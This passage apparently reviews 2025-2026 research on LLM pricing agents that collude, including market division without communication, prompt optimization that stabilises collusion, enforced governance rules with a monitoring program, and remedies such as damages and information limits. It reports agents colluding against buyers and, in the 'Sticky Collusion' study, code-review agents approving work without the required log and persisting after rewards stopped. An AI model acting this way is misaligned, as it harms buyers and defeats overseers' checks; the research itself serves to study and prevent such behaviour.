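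High prices also have a less strategic explanation. Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) reviews work suggesting that algorithms settle on high prices because they experiment too little, and that forcing them to experiment more lowers prices.

Recent experiments show that the result depends heavily on which algorithms compete. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods, where the seller with the lower price makes every sale. They paired seven standard learning algorithms in all 28 possible ways, and 25 of the pairs ended near the competitive price after ten million periods. Pairs of language models kept prices high when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every period. Their prices moved towards the competitive level when they received summaries of past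 results and chose a range of prices for many periods at a time. An auditor who checked only the models and their prompts could miss this difference in setup.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a DeepSeek model that aimed at long-run profit set prices 22% above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10% when one seller aimed only at profit in the current round. But sellers have an incentive to make collusion more stable. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that adjusting sellers' prompts to raise profits does this, and that the effect carries over to markets with different demand.

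### Dividing a market under three regimes

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether a designer can stop sellers from dividing a market. Two language models acted as sellers of two products, A and B. The first could make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and the second had the opposite costs. Each could make up to 100 units in total, and a product's price was 100 minus half the number of units of it on sale. The sellers saw up to 30 past rounds and kept notes, but could not talk to each other. Lin and colleagues (2024) had found that models in this market tend to specialise, each taking over the product it makes more cheaply.

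The sellers played under one of three regimes. In the first, nothing restrained them. In the second, their prompts banned them from coordinating output, dividing the market by product, or restricting production to raise prices. The third replaced the ban with public rules that a program enforced.

These rules form a governance graph, a published map of the standings a seller can have and the permitted moves between them. A seller starts in good standing and can then receive a warning, a fine and finally a suspension. The system works in three steps each round:

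1. A monitoring program called the Oracle looks for suspicious patterns in the public record, such as sellers changing output together, one seller dominating a product, or a seller specialising. It uses fixed thresholds and no language model.
2. A second program, the Controller, changes a seller's standing if the published rules allow the move, applies any penalty and records it in a permanent log.
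3. Each seller reads a notice with its own standing, its rival's standing and advice on how to recover.

Fines are 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200. A suspended seller can't produce for a set number of rounds. Sellers can recover by waiting out a warning or suspension, or by completing clean rounds, which earn credits that reduce their fines.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for this to deter a seller that cares only about profit:

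pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability of a penalty, S is its expected size and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the first market above, collusion is worth 2 a round to each seller. A fine of 35% of a colluding seller's 18 is 6.3, so it works only if the chance of a fine is at least 32%. If the fine takes all 18, a chance of one in nine is enough.

The researchers measured collusion with two statistics. Concentration is the sum of the sellers' squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 if two sellers split the market equally and 1 if one seller has all of it. Specialisation is the standard deviation of a seller's two outputs divided by their mean, which is 0 if the seller makes equal amounts of both products and 1 if it makes only one. The researchers compared both statistics with their values in the Nash equilibrium of a single round, then sorted each run into a tier from 0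 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The table gives averages over 90 runs per regime, with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash playing in same-model and mixed pairs.

| | No governance | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Concentration above equilibrium | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above equilibrium (more specialised seller) | 137% | 125% | 27% |
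| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The enforced rules lowered the average tier for all six pairings. The program issued at least one warning, fine or suspension in 81 of the 90 runs, so the rules did not work by threat alone. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

### Why the written ban did less

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' explanation is that a ban without consequences leaves collusion as profitable as before, and the prompt still told each seller to maximise its long-run profit. The average tier for pairs of GPT-5 Mini sellers even rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under the ban.

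Prompts can still work in some cases. When Keppo and colleagues told two GPT-5 Mini sellers to avoid colluding, prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it, close to the cost of production. The task may explain the difference. A seller that only sets a price can obey by lowering it. In the two-product market, each seller was told not to specialise but also to maximise its own profit, which requires some specialising when costs differ.

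Besides facing fines, sellers under the enforced rules received a personal notice every round, including advice to diversify, while the text of the ban stayed the same throughout. None of the three regimes had notices without fines, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices.

### Divided markets and harmed buyers

A seller that specialises does not necessarily harm buyers. In this market's Nash equilibrium, each seller makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and both products sell for about 63. Lin and colleagues' models often settled near 80 and 5 instead. At those quantities, 85 units of each product are on sale at 57.50. Buyers therefore pay less than they would under competition, and each seller earns about 1,438 a round, compared with 1,444 in equilibrium. The outcome still falls in tier 4 because the sellers are more than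 three times as specialised as in equilibrium.

A true cartel would fall in the same tier. If each seller made 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, both prices would be 70 and each seller would earn 1,800. The tiers don't separate this from the first case, in which pushing sellers back to the equilibrium quantities would raise the price. Pushing them back would also raise costs, because in equilibrium each seller makes 27 units that its rival could make for 10 less per unit.

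The main results show that enforcement made sellers divide the market less, but they don't include prices or buyers' gains, so they don't show whether buyers benefited. The fall in profits isn't enough to show that they did, because some of it may come from the fines.

A second uncertainty is whether the sellers were enforcing the high prices. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that high prices count as collusion only if sellers would punish a rival for undercutting them. To test this, they copy a running market, force one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compare how its rival behaves in the copy and the original. Q-learners responded with cuts 1.3 times as large, which made undercutting unprofitable. Only one of nine language-model pricing agents that acted from a prompt alone punished undercutting. Many of the others followed fixed rules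 that did not depend on the market.

Training can produce sellers that punish price cuts and sellers that don't. Tran and Yu trained some copies of a small Qwen model against a rival that copied the model's last price, and others against a rival that undercut it. When paired with themselves, both types could earn the same near-monopoly profits. Those trained against the copying rival never punished a price cut. Those trained against the undercutting rival learned to match cuts, but this made undercutting unprofitable in only four of nine training runs.

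Keppo and colleagues disagree about what to measure, arguing that high prices harm consumers whatever process produced them. That seems right for deciding whether buyers need protection, but Tran and Yu's test matters for choosing the remedy. Sellers that misread their market might lower their prices if they understood it better, while a cartel that punishes cheats would not.

### Putting buyers into the sellers' payoffs

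One remedy is to penalize sellers for the harm they do to buyers. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested this with pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers. The program estimated how likely a regulator would be to detect the current prices, multiplied that probability by the seller's accumulated overcharges, and subtracted the result from the seller's profit. The sellers saw only their reduced profits, not the formula.

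Garra measured prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 the monopoly level. With a prompt that discouraged unprofitable actions, the sellers' prices averaged 0.57 without a remedy, 0.24 when the prompt also warned them that the market was monitored, and 0.08 when they faced expected damages. When a different prompt reminded sellers that undercutting increases sales, they priced below the competitive level even without a remedy. Each result comes from only seven runs with one model, but the ranking suggests that changing payoffs lowers prices more than a warning does.

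To set damages, the regulator must know the competitive price, which is harder to work out in a real market than in a simulation. A designer could instead train each agent to maximise everyone's welfare, including buyers'. In the first market, such agents would make 12 units and give them away, so no firm would want to use them. The planners described earlier face the same choice of whose welfare to maximise.

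### Giving buyers a seat or a veto

If buyers can bargain with the sellers, cooperation could leave everyone better off than competition does. In the first market, the sellers could make 12 units and supply them for a fixed fee, like a membership. The 12 units are worth a total of 72 to buyers, and the fee determines how buyers and sellers divide that amount.

If the sellers would compete if no deal is reached, the Nash bargaining solution adds 8/3 to each party's payoff, giving the buyers about 34.7 and each seller about 18.7. If the sellers would collude instead, each party gets 24. That is better for the buyers than collusion but worse than the 32 they would get from ordinary competition, so including them in the bargaining is a poor substitute for preventing collusion.

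There are also many buyers, and someone would have to choose an agent to represent them. Giving that agent a veto would be simpler, since it would only have to block contracts that raise prices. But the agent can't block an arrangement that nobody proposed, and in *Institutional AI* the sellers divided the market without exchanging messages.

### Limiting what sellers can agree on or see

A designer could let sellers make contracts about delivery or quality but not about prices and quantities, and could also restrict what sellers know about each other. Keppo and colleagues found that denying one seller access to its rival's past prices reduced the markup from 22% to 7%. They connect this result to the US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, which targeted the use of competitors' private data in pricing software. With GPT-5 Mini, the markup fell proportionally less, from 57% to 42%.

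Rules that stop sellers from specialising or seeing data about rivals' prices also block useful cooperation. Specialising lets sellers divide the work by cost, and the price data may help a seller understand what customers want. A designer who can measure prices directly would do better to penalise high prices than specialisation.

Limits may also fail if they come after agents have begun to collude. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of models that checked each other's code. The rules required them to see a complete log before approving the work, but the log was too long to send, and the models earned rewards by approving anyway. Once this habit had formed, Cahyono announced that the rewards had stopped. The pairs still broke the rule in 56% to 100% of episodes, depending on the model. Fines did not reliably stop them, but erasing both agents' memories did, as did letting them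 send the full log, which removed the reason for the violation. Selling agents that keep notes on their strategy might likewise keep dividing a market among themselves, although the study did not involve a market.

### Keeping sellers in competition

More sellers would help buyers in the first market even without monitoring. Three competing sellers make 3 units each, the price falls to 3, and the buyers' gain rises from 32 to 40.5. But if all three collude, they can still hold total output at 6.

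In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, adding a third seller did not help. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, but only 11% above it with four and 3% with five. Garra had more success adding a third seller that set random prices around the original competitive level. Both language models then priced below the new competitive level. Some of the fall in prices came from ordinary competition with a third product. Keeping an extra seller in a real market would also cost money.

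Variety among selling agents protects buyers less reliably. In Keppo and colleagues' study, pairing a language model with a Q-learner cut the markup to between 2% and 8%. Pairing a large model with a smaller one left it at 21%, because the smaller model learned to follow the larger one's price. In *Institutional AI*, mixed pairs divided the market about as much as pairs of the same model. Bichler and colleagues found that some mixed pairs keep prices above cost without agreeing on a common price, with one seller setting a high price and the other repeatedly undercutting it.

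Under competition, sellers also lose the gains they could make by sharing work. In *Institutional AI*'s market, production in equilibrium costs about 530 more a round than it needs to. Still, competition is the safer default when cooperation could save little, because the designer doesn't have to know buyers' values or detect a conspiracy.

### Markets built for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agent markets deliberately rather than letting them emerge by accident. It suggests auctions to allocate resources fairly, separate currencies for agents, and credentials that let agents establish trust. It also proposes "mission economies", in which market incentives direct agents towards a shared social goal. No experiments show how well these measures would prevent collusion. Bidders in an auction can coordinate just as sellers do. A mission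 economy is designed to take outsiders' interests into account, but it still requires someone to choose the shared goal.

The main design choice in Tomašev and colleagues' scheme is how open an agent market should be to the human economy. A partly closed market could stop a crash among agents from spreading to people who don't trade there, but it wouldn't protect the buyers who do. Buyers with weaker agents would be especially exposed, because more capable agents tend to negotiate better deals. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that no single company or government controls how open these markets become, so keeping them partly closed is a collective action problem.
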